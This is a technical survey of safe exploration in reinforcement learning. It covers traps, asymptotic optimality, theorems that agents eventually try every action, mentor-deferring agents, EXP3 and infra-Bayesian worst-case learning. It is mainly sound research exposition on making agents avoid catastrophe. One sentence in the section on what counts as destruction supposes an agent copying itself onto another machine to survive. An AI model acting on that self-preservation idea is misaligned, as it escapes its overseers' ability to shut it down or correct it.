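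The trap also weakens the argument for exploring when in doubt. At γ = 0.9, trying a trap loses 0.5, which is as much as ignoring a good action and ten times as much as trying a bad action that isn't a trap.

An exact planner takes all this into account if its probabilities are right, but simpler rules may ignore q. A Thompson sampler draws the good model with probability 0.3 each round whatever q is, so it always tries the new action eventually. If every bad action is a trap (q = 0.7), the sampler's value at γ = 0.9 is 0.34, compared with 0.5 for an agent that never tries the new action. UCB also tries the new action whatever q is, as does Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent.

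### Ergodicity and its substitutes

Most reinforcement learning theory rules out traps by assuming ergodicity, which the first section introduced. The example with a trap isn't ergodic because no policy leads out of it.

Without some such assumption, no learner can promise low regret. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. If the rewards are 1 and 0, an agent that picks the wrong action has a regret of T − 1 after T rounds. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of (T − 1)/2, and no rule can guarantee a lower expected regret whichever action is the good one.

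Researchers have several ways around the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some reset the agent to its starting point from time to time. Others tell it in advance which actions cause catastrophe, or give it a safe policy to begin with. A less obvious way is to judge the agent only by how well it does from its current state. By that standard, an agent that has made an irreversible mistake does perfectly if all the actions left to it are equally bad.

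### Asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 definition of asymptotic optimality compares two values from the current history onwards: V*, the highest value that any policy could get, and V^π, the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V* − V^π goes to 0 with probability 1 in every computable environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all rounds so far goes to 0 with probability 1 in every such environment.

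Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference between strong and weak optimality with a bandit whose two actions give a reward of 1 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Strong optimality requires the probability of taking the better action to approach 1, while weak optimality requires only that the share of rounds in which the agent takes it approach 1. An agent that takes the worse action only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does so ten times in the first 1,000 rounds, so it meets the weak condition on this bandit but not the strong one.

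Both conditions give strange results when there is a trap. If an agent springs the trap in its first round, V* and V^π are both 0 from then on, so the gap is 0 and the agent meets both conditions. An agent that always takes the known action avoids the trap but fails both, because its gap stays at 0.5 in the environment where the new action is good.

An agent that must succeed in every computable environment can never stop exploring, since an action's results might change after any number of rounds. Leike points out that if an agent explores enough, it sometimes takes each action, so the on-policy convergence described in the previous section applies to all actions.

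Simple random exploration isn't enough. Suppose an agent explores with probability 1/t in round t, and can learn something important only by exploring in rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its chances of exploring in those rounds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so on average it explores in just one of them in its whole life. An agent whose exploration fades more slowly can still miss rarer events.

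A fixed timetable for exploration doesn't work either. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) reports an earlier proof that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal. Such a policy has to keep exploring for long stretches, and its value drops each time. A random policy can let its probability of exploring go to 0 and still explore infinitely often. If it explores with probability 1/t in round t, it explores on average about 7 times in the first 1,000 rounds and 14 times in the first million, and the total keeps growing without limit.

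### Three agents that explore enough

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extends Thompson sampling to any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The agent draws an environment and follows the best policy for it for a whole effective horizon, instead of drawing a new one every round. The effective horizon is the number of rounds needed to cover all but a small share ε of the discounted weight. At γ = 0.9, the 22 rounds given in the first section correspond to ε = 0.1, and ε = 0.01 gives 44 rounds. The agent lowers ε over time, so it follows later draws for longer.

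Following one sampled environment for many rounds matters in Lattimore and Hutter's harder example, where "down" gives no reward until the agent has chosen it many times in a row. Suppose the run must last ten rounds, and the agent assigns probability 0.3 to the environment in which "down" is eventually rewarded. An agent that sampled a new environment every round would complete a given run of ten about once in 170,000 attempts, while one that follows each sample for 22 rounds completes the run three times in ten.

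The posterior probability of the true environment never goes to 0, so the agent keeps drawing it and following the best policy for it. A false environment that predicts more reward loses probability when the agent acts on the prediction and the reward doesn't come. Leike and his co-authors prove that the expected gap between V* and V^π goes to 0, which they call asymptotic optimality in mean. Later papers class this result as weak optimality, although the two definitions differ slightly. Leike and his co-authors also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes, an assumption they call unavoidable.

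BayesExp, mentioned in the previous section, switches between seeking reward and seeking information. *AIXIjs* (2017), Aslanides's account of a software demonstration, describes how. The agent normally follows the policy with the highest expected reward, but it also calculates how much information it could gain about which environment it is in. When this exceeds a threshold, which falls towards 0 over time, the agent ignores reward and pursues information for an effective horizon. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent has only a finite amount of information to gain, so its bursts of exploration become rarer.

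In the example with a trap, trying the new action and then the known one reveals which of the three models is true. This gives 0.61 nats of information if q is 0, and 0.90 nats if q is 0.1. So the possibility of a trap makes the new action more attractive to an agent that seeks information, at least when it has nothing else to learn. BayesExp will try the new action once its threshold is low enough, whatever q is.

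The 2019 paper's own agent is called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, and it achieves strong asymptotic optimality. Inq considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length m, each one chosen to yield as much information as possible. It also considers continuing expeditions that it could have started up to m − 1 rounds ago. In each round, it takes the next action of a given expedition with probability:

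min{1 / (m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain}

η is a constant that sets how much the agent explores. The first term keeps the total probability at or below 1. It caps the probability of one-round expeditions at 1/2 and of each three-round expedition at 1/36.

Inq must choose in each round whether to continue an expedition, so its probability of finishing a particular three-round expedition is at most about 1 in 47,000, apart from rounds in which its other policies happen to pick the same actions. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because an agent committed to finishing long expeditions would suffer repeated drops in value. Inq's probability of exploring goes to 0 as it runs out of things to learn, and by then it can predict the results of every expedition. The proof requires a bounded horizon, meaning the agent doesn't look further and further ahead as it ages.

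### Why these agents try everything

In 2020, Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved a theorem about what this exploration leads to in a dangerous environment. It applies to any agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Its one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action has a value that approaches 1, the maximum. The agent may still get a reward of 1 infinitely often, provided such rewards don't fill almost all of its horizon. The two-action example violates the assumption when the new action is good and gives a reward of 1 forever, but would satisfy it if a good new action gave 0.9.

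The proof begins with a lemma called Try Everything. Suppose a situation recurs forever and a computer could recognise it. Then for any plan that a computer could carry out and any number of rounds m, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow the plan for m rounds from that situation infinitely often.

To see why, suppose an agent presses a certain button three times and never again, though it always could. A second environment might behave exactly like the true one until the fourth press and then pay 1 in every round. A computer could simulate this environment, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it. The agent never presses the button a fourth time, so it gets the same results in both environments. In the second one, pressing the button always has value 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the value the agent actually gets eventually stays below 1 by some fixed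 margin, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

The proof extends to longer plans one round at a time. An agent that carries out the first m − 1 rounds of a plan infinitely often must also take the next step infinitely often, for the same reason. The imagined environment mirrors the dogmatic prior from the previous section, but with a possible heaven behind every action the agent has given up instead of a hell behind every act of disobedience.

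To prove the theorem, suppose that some recognisable situation recurs forever, and that following a certain fixed-length plan from there would cause an event with probability above some fixed ε. By the lemma, the agent follows that plan infinitely often. Each attempt multiplies the chance that the event still hasn't happened by at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.001, that chance is at most 37 per cent after 1,000 separate attempts and less than 0.005 per cent after 10,000. So, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that such opportunities stop recurring. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, this conclusion applies only to opportunities that recur in a positive share of all rounds.

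Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps when traps exist. The new result is stronger because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

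### What "destroyed or incapacitated" covers

The theorem applies to any event, good or bad. Its name, "Curiosity Killed (or Incapacitated) the Strong Cat", comes from the case where the event is the agent's destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave destruction undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect later results. Either definition could be wrong in some cases. An agent might arrange for a copy of itself to run on another machine before the original stopped receiving rewards, and some people would say that it had survived.

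If destruction becomes inaccessible, after some point the agent has no recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. The paper calls such an agent incapacitated. It concedes that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the power to destroy itself. But it argues that a person or an autopilot would lose much of their ordinary ability along with that power, since even a pen can be dangerous.

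The word "incapacitated" also covers some milder cases. Suppose a tool has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent on first use, and engineers halve the risk after each use in a way that the agent can't reverse. The agent could use the tool forever with a total risk of less than 2 per cent. If the tool were the only danger, destruction would count as inaccessible under the theorem, because the risk eventually falls below any fixed ε. But this agent hardly seems incapacitated. Precautions under the agent's own control would not protect it in the same way, because the lemma implies that it would eventually try going without them.

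The theorem does not apply to agents that aren't asymptotically optimal, such as AIXI, which may stop exploring. A designer can also settle for a guarantee that covers fewer environments, excluding those where every action the agent abandons would have led to a heaven. The No Heaven assumption leaves less room for exceptions than it seems to, because Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything, whether or not a heaven is within reach.

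The theorem also describes only what happens over infinite time. A machine that people run for ten years might explore too little to come to harm. To say how much danger these agents face in practice, we would need a bound on how fast they explore, which the theorem doesn't provide.

### Mentee: letting someone else explore

Parents arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can survive most mistakes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may need something like parenting. They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, a person or system that can choose actions on the agent's behalf.

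Mentee has a prior over environments and another over the policies that the mentor might be following. In each round, it works out how much it would expect to learn about both if the mentor took over for m rounds, for every m. It also looks at the same estimates from up to m − 1 rounds earlier, as Inq does. The probability of deferring to the mentor is:

β = Σ 1 / (m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × expected information gain}

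The sum runs over all lengths m and all these starting points. In the remaining rounds, Mentee follows the policy with the highest expected reward. It updates its beliefs about the mentor only when the mentor chose the action, which avoids the mistake described earlier of treating its own choices as an expert's.

Cohen and colleagues prove that if the agent, Mentee, has a bounded horizon, its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to 0 and its long-run value is at least as high as the mentor's. Both priors have finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn from the mentor. Once Mentee has learned it, it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and would switch if its own policy were earning less.

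The experiment used a 10 × 10 grid of cells containing walls, reward dispensers and traps. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 in every round from then on. The mentor had the trap locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The researchers compared Mentee with Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor, using approximate planning six moves ahead at γ = 0.99.

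Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the three other agents and its mentor. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor in 6.7 per cent of rounds, give or take 2.5 percentage points. The researchers report similar results with other random seeds, but the mentor was easy to beat because it moved at random.

Mentee's prior also helped it in this test. The prior assigned equal probability to an unknown cell being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. A 1/4 chance of −30 per round forever far outweighs the 0.75 per round available from a dispenser, so Mentee had a strong reason to stay out of unknown cells unless the mentor led it there.

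With a less pessimistic prior, Mentee could enter a trap by itself. In the two-action example with q = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, trying the new action has value 0.57, so the reward-seeking part of Mentee would try it without asking the mentor. It would do so even after watching the mentor avoid the action for years, because it treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent and so doesn't count the avoidance as a sign of danger. Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalised badly.

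### Delegative reinforcement learning

An agent could instead take an action in a given state only if it has already seen the mentor take that action there. According to Cohen and colleagues, Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019), in which the agent delegates some of its choices to an advisor, uses this rule.

This method needs a better mentor than Mentee does. The mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best action in each state. In return, the agent can end up doing much better than the mentor. Plaut and colleagues describe the guarantee as asymptotically optimal reward, meaning that the average regret goes to 0 as the discount factor approaches 1.

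In the two-action example, suppose the mentor takes the new action one time in ten if it is good, and never if it is a trap. If the action is good, an agent that delegates every round sees the mentor take it after ten rounds on average, and can use it from then on. If it is a trap, neither of them takes it. The agent also learns from rounds in which the mentor doesn't take the new action. After 22 such rounds in a row, the probability that the action is good has fallen from 0.3 to about 0.04, and the agent can reasonably stop delegating.

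However, the agent can wait to see every safe action only if the number of states is limited. A robot that never sees exactly the same scene twice would never have seen its mentor act in the current one. The theory assumes finitely many states that the agent can observe fully, and the regret bound grows in proportion to their number. It also requires the agent to compute a posterior, which Kosoy makes manageable by assuming finitely many hypotheses.

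### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. In each round the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The agent never sees these payoffs, because in practice people find out whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

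The paper's main assumption is local generalisation. If the agent responds to input x with the action the mentor would take for input x′, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. A doctor makes this kind of assumption when treating a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray like a 3 mm one.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks too rarely is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. The safe action for each section is chosen independently, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. Within each section, the other action carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle.

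Suppose there are a million rounds, 1,000 sections and L = 1, and the agent asks 100 times. It must guess in at least 900 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 4,000. Its chance of surviving them all is about e^(−112), even though the mentor's policy is perfectly safe. This argument requires the number of sections to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. With a million sections, each mistake would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with probability at least about 0.61.

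The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The standard measures of simplicity used here are the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension, which describe how many different patterns a class of policies can produce. For the VC dimension, the inputs must also be somewhat random, not chosen entirely by an adversary. Under these conditions, the paper's algorithm has an extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor, that goes to 0 as the number of rounds grows. The share of rounds in which it asks for help also goes to 0.

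The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, occasionally queries the mentor at random, and lowers the weight of the policies that got the answer wrong. This limits the number of mistakes. Before taking the action a policy recommends, the algorithm also checks whether the mentor chose that action for an input close enough to the current one, and queries the mentor if not. This limits the damage that any one mistake can do.

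The 2024 paper covers only avoiding catastrophe and leaves open whether an agent could also earn high reward when its actions have permanent effects. Plaut and colleagues answered this in 2025. They define regret by running the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting state and comparing their total rewards. An agent that goes to hell while the mentor goes to heaven therefore has a regret of T − 1, even if it then acts as well as possible in hell.

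The proof splits this regret into the part that comes from being in worse states than the mentor would be in and the part that comes from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same state. An agent with a very low total risk of catastrophe must have transition probabilities close to the mentor's, so it mostly reaches similar states. If rewards also satisfy local generalisation, regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on the extra risk. If the extra risk shrinks as T grows, regret grows more slowly than T.

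For situations that take n numbers to describe, both regret and the number of questions grow roughly as:

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

Total regret and the number of times the agent asks both grow more slowly than T, so the average regret and the rate of asking go to 0. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such result for environments with irreversible effects and infinitely many states. The agent also needs no prior knowledge of how the environment works.

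But in realistic cases the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 32,000 questions over a million rounds if n is 1, and about 530,000 if n is 10. With n = 10, the agent would need about 10²² rounds to get down to asking in one round out of ten. The paper calls the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and suggests that records of past decisions could reduce the number of questions.

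### What the mentor has to provide

| Approach | Environment | Mentor | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | Any computable environment | Any policy in the agent's prior; people must trust it to explore safely | Value at least the mentor's in the long run; probability of deferring goes to 0 |
| Delegative reinforcement learning (Kosoy) | Finitely many observable states and finitely many hypotheses | Only safe actions, with some chance of the best one | Average regret against the best policy goes to 0 as γ approaches 1 |
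| Asking when unfamiliar (Plaut and colleagues, 2025) | Infinitely many observable states; similar states call for similar actions | Any policy in a known, learnable class | Regret against the mentor and number of questions both grow more slowly than T |

All three approaches rely partly on the mentor for safety. If the mentor is reckless, an agent can match its performance and still be destroyed. Plaut and colleagues accept this in their 2024 paper and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe. That is sensible advice for surgery or driving, where competent people exist, but it helps less with tasks that nobody has done before, where exploration would teach the most.

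A mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this would be better than Mentee if the mentor could recognise danger as it arose, because it would interfere less with an agent that was doing well. But they suspect that in complicated environments a person may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and may not be able to recognise the danger when someone else attempts it. A mentor who chooses the actions can keep the agent safe without recognising such dangers.

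Matching the mentor may also be a low standard. If the mentor in the two-action example always takes the known action, an agent that does the same has no regret under the 2025 definition, even if the new action would have given twice the reward. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm would be unlikely to discover this, because it learns only from the mentor's answers and not from rewards. Mentee could discover it, but only by trying the new action itself and risking the trap.

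The agent must also know when to ask its mentor for help. If it fails to notice that a situation is new, it will act on its own, however good its mentor is. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm needs an exact measure of how far the present situation is from earlier ones. They compare this to perfectly detecting unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem. Mentee needs a posterior over all computable environments, which no machine can calculate exactly.

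Cohen and colleagues list several other methods that don't need a mentor, including training in simulation and taking only actions that probably allow a return to the present state. Some agents also maximise their reward in the worst case they consider plausible. In the two-action example, an agent that required a 95 per cent chance of being able to return would try the new action only if q were at most 0.05. A planner with the same beliefs would be less cautious, since at γ = 0.9 it would try the action at any q up to 0.256. The cautious agent would also need a reliable estimate of q, which it can't get by trying the action. Plaut and colleagues suggest that near misses might supply some of the missing evidence, but they don't include this kind of learning in their model. For example, someone who recovers from serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards.

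## Hedging when none of the agent's models may be right

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the true environment is among the agent's models. An agent smaller than its world can't count on this. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that the physical world involves far more computation than any agent inside it can carry out, so a set of models that included an exact description of the world would be too large to use.

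In the noisy version of the two-action example, the agent has a "good" model, in which the new action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and a "bad" model, in which the probability is 0.2. Suppose the true probability is 0.5, so both models are wrong. Each success multiplies the odds of "good" against "bad" by 4, and each failure divides them by 4. After 100 trials, a difference of 10 between successes and failures is common, and it shifts the odds by a factor of about a million. The agent is then almost certain of a false model, and which one it believes depends on chance. If it settles on 0.8, it will turn down a guaranteed reward of 0.7 and keep taking the new action, which gives 0.5 on average.

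On-policy convergence, which made a Bayesian agent's forecasts of its own results reliable, no longer applies. Updating still shifts weight towards the models that have predicted best, but choosing actions using those models may lead to poor choices. The earlier agent that modelled an alternating action as a fair coin had this problem.

### Spreading choices by past success

An agent can instead ignore the question of which model is true and favour whatever has worked. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, adapted an earlier weight-update rule to the problem of dividing resources among options in the worst case. Their algorithm, Hedge, gives every option a starting weight of 1. In each round, the agent picks an option with probability proportional to its weight, sees what all the options paid, and updates each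 weight:

new weight = old weight × exp(η × reward)

The constant η sets how fast the agent adapts. The rule resembles a Bayesian update, but it weights options instead of claims about the world, and no result can reduce a weight to zero.

The new action in the first section pays 0 for 50 rounds and 1 from then on. Suppose this happens whether or not the agent takes it, and that the agent sees what both actions pay. With η = 0.1, Hedge gives the new action a probability of 8 per cent after 50 rounds, 50 per cent after 100 and 92 per cent after 150.

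Hedge needs full feedback. Slivkins calls it foundational partly because bandit algorithms use it as a component, and the best known of these is EXP3. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, define it for K actions, with a constant ε that sets the share of random exploration. Each round has three steps:

- Choose action i with probability p(i) = (1 − ε) × w(i) / (sum of all weights) + ε / K.
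- Estimate the reward of the chosen action as its actual reward divided by p(i), and the reward of every other action as 0.
- Multiply each weight w(i) by exp(ε × estimated reward / K).

Dividing by the probability makes up for the rounds in which the agent didn't take the action. Suppose the new action always pays 1 and the agent takes it 5 per cent of the time. Its estimated reward is 1/0.05 = 20 in the rounds when the agent takes it and 0 in the rest, which averages 1. Without the division, the new action would be credited with an average of 0.05 per round, while the known action, which pays 0.5 on average and is taken 95 per cent of the time, would be credited with 0.475. The agent would keep favouring the known action because it took it more often.

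The estimates are right on average but vary widely. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the method as turning bandit feedback into imaginary full feedback with a higher variance. The random exploration limits this variance, because no estimate can exceed K/ε. Exploring also stops the agent from abandoning an action that starts badly and improves later.

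Auer and colleagues prove that, with a suitable ε, EXP3's expected regret over T rounds is below 2.63√(TK ln K) for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. Suppose the new action gives 0 for fifty rounds and 1 thereafter, so that always choosing it gives a total reward of 950 over 1,000 rounds. The bound is about 98, so EXP3's expected total is at least 852. The Bayesian agent with two models tries the action once, never tries it again, and gets a total of 499.5.

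This protection greatly reduces the agent's value when its models are right. In the basic two-action example at γ = 0.9, EXP3 with ε = 0.2, about the recommended setting for 22 rounds, has a value of roughly 0.44. This is worse than the 0.5 from never trying the new action, and much worse than the exact planner's 0.615. EXP3 starts by choosing at random and makes no use of the fact that one trial is enough.

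### The price of seeing one result

*Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) sets the two algorithms' guarantees side by side. Hedge's regret is of order √(T ln K), and EXP3's is of order √(TK ln K). For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, these come to about 152 and 480. The second is larger by a factor of √10, because an agent that sees one result in ten has much noisier estimates to work with. (These figures leave out constants. With its constant, the EXP3 bound is about 1,260, or 0.13 per round.)

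Both grow much faster than the logarithmic regret in Lai and Robbins's theorem. Auer and colleagues argue that this is because of the order in which T and the reward distributions are chosen, not because the environment is malicious. Lai and Robbins fix the actions' reward distributions and then let T grow, so any difference between the actions eventually becomes easy to detect. Someone who chooses the distributions after seeing T can make the difference just too small to detect in T rounds. Regret of order √(KT) is then unavoidable even when the rewards are ordinary random draws.

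An agent can also hedge over strategies. Auer and colleagues give a version of EXP3 whose regret against the best of N strategies is of order √(KT ln N) for K actions and T rounds. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 830 for a thousand strategies and 1,180 for a million. Each strategy could be a policy derived from one of the agent's models, so the agent can use a great many models without assuming that any of them is right.

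### When the environment reacts

All these bounds compare the agent with a fixed action or strategy on the payments as they came up. As the first section explained, that comparison can mislead when payments depend on what the agent did before. Write fₜ for the loss in round t, which may depend on every action up to then, and X₁, X₂ and so on for the agent's actions. Against an alternative action y, the two measures are:

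standard regret = E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)]

policy regret = E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that the standard measure has no natural interpretation against an environment that adapts.

Standard regret and policy regret can rank agents in opposite ways. In the version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 5, an agent that always takes one box collects 10 per round. Its standard regret is 5 per round, because taking both boxes would have paid 15 with the predictor's decision held fixed, but its policy regret is 0. An agent that always takes both boxes collects 5 per round. Its standard regret is 0, but its policy regret is 5 per round.

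EXP3 can fail this way. Arora and colleagues describe an environment that copies EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability EXP3 is about to give it. The probabilities even out, so with two actions EXP3 loses about 0.5 per round and has almost no standard regret. A player who stuck with either action would lose less and less per round, because the copy would keep lowering that action's probability and therefore its loss.

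Repeating actions in blocks, the remedy from the first section, works for EXP3 too if the environment remembers only the last m actions. When EXP3 receives just the average loss for each block of τ rounds, Arora and colleagues bound its policy regret by:

τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

R is the ordinary regret bound for the number of blocks. The middle term covers the start of each block, when the environment is still reacting to the previous action. With two actions, a million rounds and a memory of ten, blocks of about 350 rounds keep policy regret below about 87,000, or 0.09 per round. The ordinary regret bound for the same problem is about 3,100.

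### Choosing for the worst case in a set

An agent can also hedge by keeping a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The usual motivation is an experiment Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961, which *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) works through. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. A second contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. People usually value a $100 bet on red the same as a $100 bet on black from the same urn, but they value both bets less for the second urn. If value is proportional to money, no single probability explains this, because the two bets on each urn would have to be worth $100 together.

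A set of probabilities can explain it. Suppose the chance of red from the second urn lies anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a person values each bet by its worst case. Each bet is then worth $40, compared with $50 for the first urn. The decision rule is maximin:

choose the action with the largest value of (minimum over the set of E[reward])

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989. Randomising can improve the worst case. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on has an expected payment of $50 whatever the urn contains.

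In the two-action example, suppose the chance p that the new action is good could be anything from 0.05 to 0.6. At γ = 0.9, trying the new action once and then keeping the better of the two has value 0.45 + 0.55p.

| Policy | Value if p = 0.05 | Value if p = 0.6 | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never try | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Try once | 0.4775 | 0.78 | 0.4775 | 0.0225 |

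A maximin agent refuses to try the new action. The last column gives each policy's largest regret, which is the most it can fall short of the better policy for the same p. A minimax regret agent minimises this shortfall, so it tries the new action, since it could gain much and would risk little by doing so.

Minimax regret has its own awkward feature, which is that adding an option the agent doesn't choose can change its choice among the others. For example, if we add a third option worth 1 when p is 0.05 and 0 when p is 0.6, the largest regrets become 0.5 for never trying the new action, 0.5225 for trying it and 0.78 for the third option. If the agent must pick one outright, it switches from trying the new action to never trying it.

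### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning based on worst-case choice. Vanessa Kosoy originated most of its ideas and developed them with Alexander Appel. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they explain that an agent can't hope to learn a world more complex than itself, but can hope to learn some of that world's properties. Each hypothesis is therefore a set of environments that share a property, and the agent assumes that an adversary called Murphy picks the worst one.

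This solves the alternating example. The agent can use the hypothesis that the new action gives a reward of 1 in odd-numbered rounds and an unrestricted reward in even-numbered ones. In the worst case, the new action gives 0 in every even round, so the agent takes it in odd rounds and the known action in even rounds. This guarantees an average reward of 0.75, however complicated the pattern in even rounds is.

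The approach can also handle environments that depend on the agent's policy. For Newcomb's problem, the set contains one environment in which the predictor expected the agent to take one box and another in which it expected the agent to take both. If the agent's choice contradicts the prediction, it receives an infinite reward, which Diffractor and Vanessa call Nirvana. Murphy avoids Nirvana, so it always picks the environment with the correct prediction. The agent then gets 10 for taking one box and 5 for taking both, so it takes one. This version works only for policies that don't randomise.

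Kosoy's 2024 thesis applies the idea to bandits. Each action has a fixed but unknown set of probability distributions over outcomes, and in each round an adversary may choose any distribution from the set. In one example, an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights, and residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant, but the split depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights themselves. The algorithm can learn the total and guard against the worst split. It builds on UCB, so it is optimistic about which hypothesis holds, but it assumes the worst about everything that hypothesis leaves open.

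Kosoy proves that regret grows roughly as √T for hypotheses with a suitable linear structure. This is a weaker kind of regret, because it compares the agent's reward with the best reward it could have guaranteed had it known the sets, rather than with that of the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy defend this choice by citing an earlier proof that, in some reinforcement learning problems of this type, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

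Their 2025 paper covers a much wider range of problems. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all of them can benefit from the strongest. For example, if the new action always yields at least 0.7 on average, the hypothesis that it yields at least 0.2 is also true, but the agent's average reward still approaches 0.7 or more.

To forecast results, the agent runs an internal prediction market, loosely similar to the auction among hypotheses described earlier. Each hypothesis has a bettor, which profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts fall outside the set it allows. The bettors' total wealth stays constant, so none can profit reliably forever, and the forecasts must come to agree with every true hypothesis. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates reward. Without it, the market could keep forecasting 0.9 for an action that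 yields a reward of 0.8, because 0.9 is consistent with the true hypothesis that the reward is at least 0.7.

This method reduces regret over T episodes from order T^(2/3) to order √T in reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions and episodes of fixed length. Over a million episodes, that is a reduction from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring other factors. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve the same rate.

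These results don't protect an agent from permanent traps. A hypothesis counts as true only if it holds after every possible history. If trying the new action can permanently ruin the known action, then "the known action yields a reward of 0.5" is false, and the regret bound no longer guarantees the agent 0.5.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use worst-case choice to avoid dangers that nobody has specified. Their agent ranks its models by ordinary Bayesian posterior probability and selects the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 per cent. It then follows the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest. Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent sometimes defers to a mentor.

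The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, we can define an environment that matches the true one until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. No evidence can distinguish the two before E happens. If this second environment is among the models the agent takes into account, causing E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or defers. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses hell environments in the same way, but here the designer wants them to deter the agent.

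Let w be the prior probability of the true environment, and let the twin be c times as probable. The chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most:

(1 − β) / (c × w)

If c is 0.1 and w is 0.01, keeping this below 1 per cent requires a β of 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment gains probability before the agent takes over. With w close to 1, a β of about 0.999 would be enough.

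The event only has to be simple enough for the agent's models to detect, so the designer never has to describe it. This applies equally to a first explosion and a first cure. But the agent does more than imitate its mentor. If heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives a reward of 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is among the agent's models. To make this plausible, they allow a very large class of models, such as every environment whose probabilities a computer could approximate. They accept that the resulting agent is impossible to run exactly.

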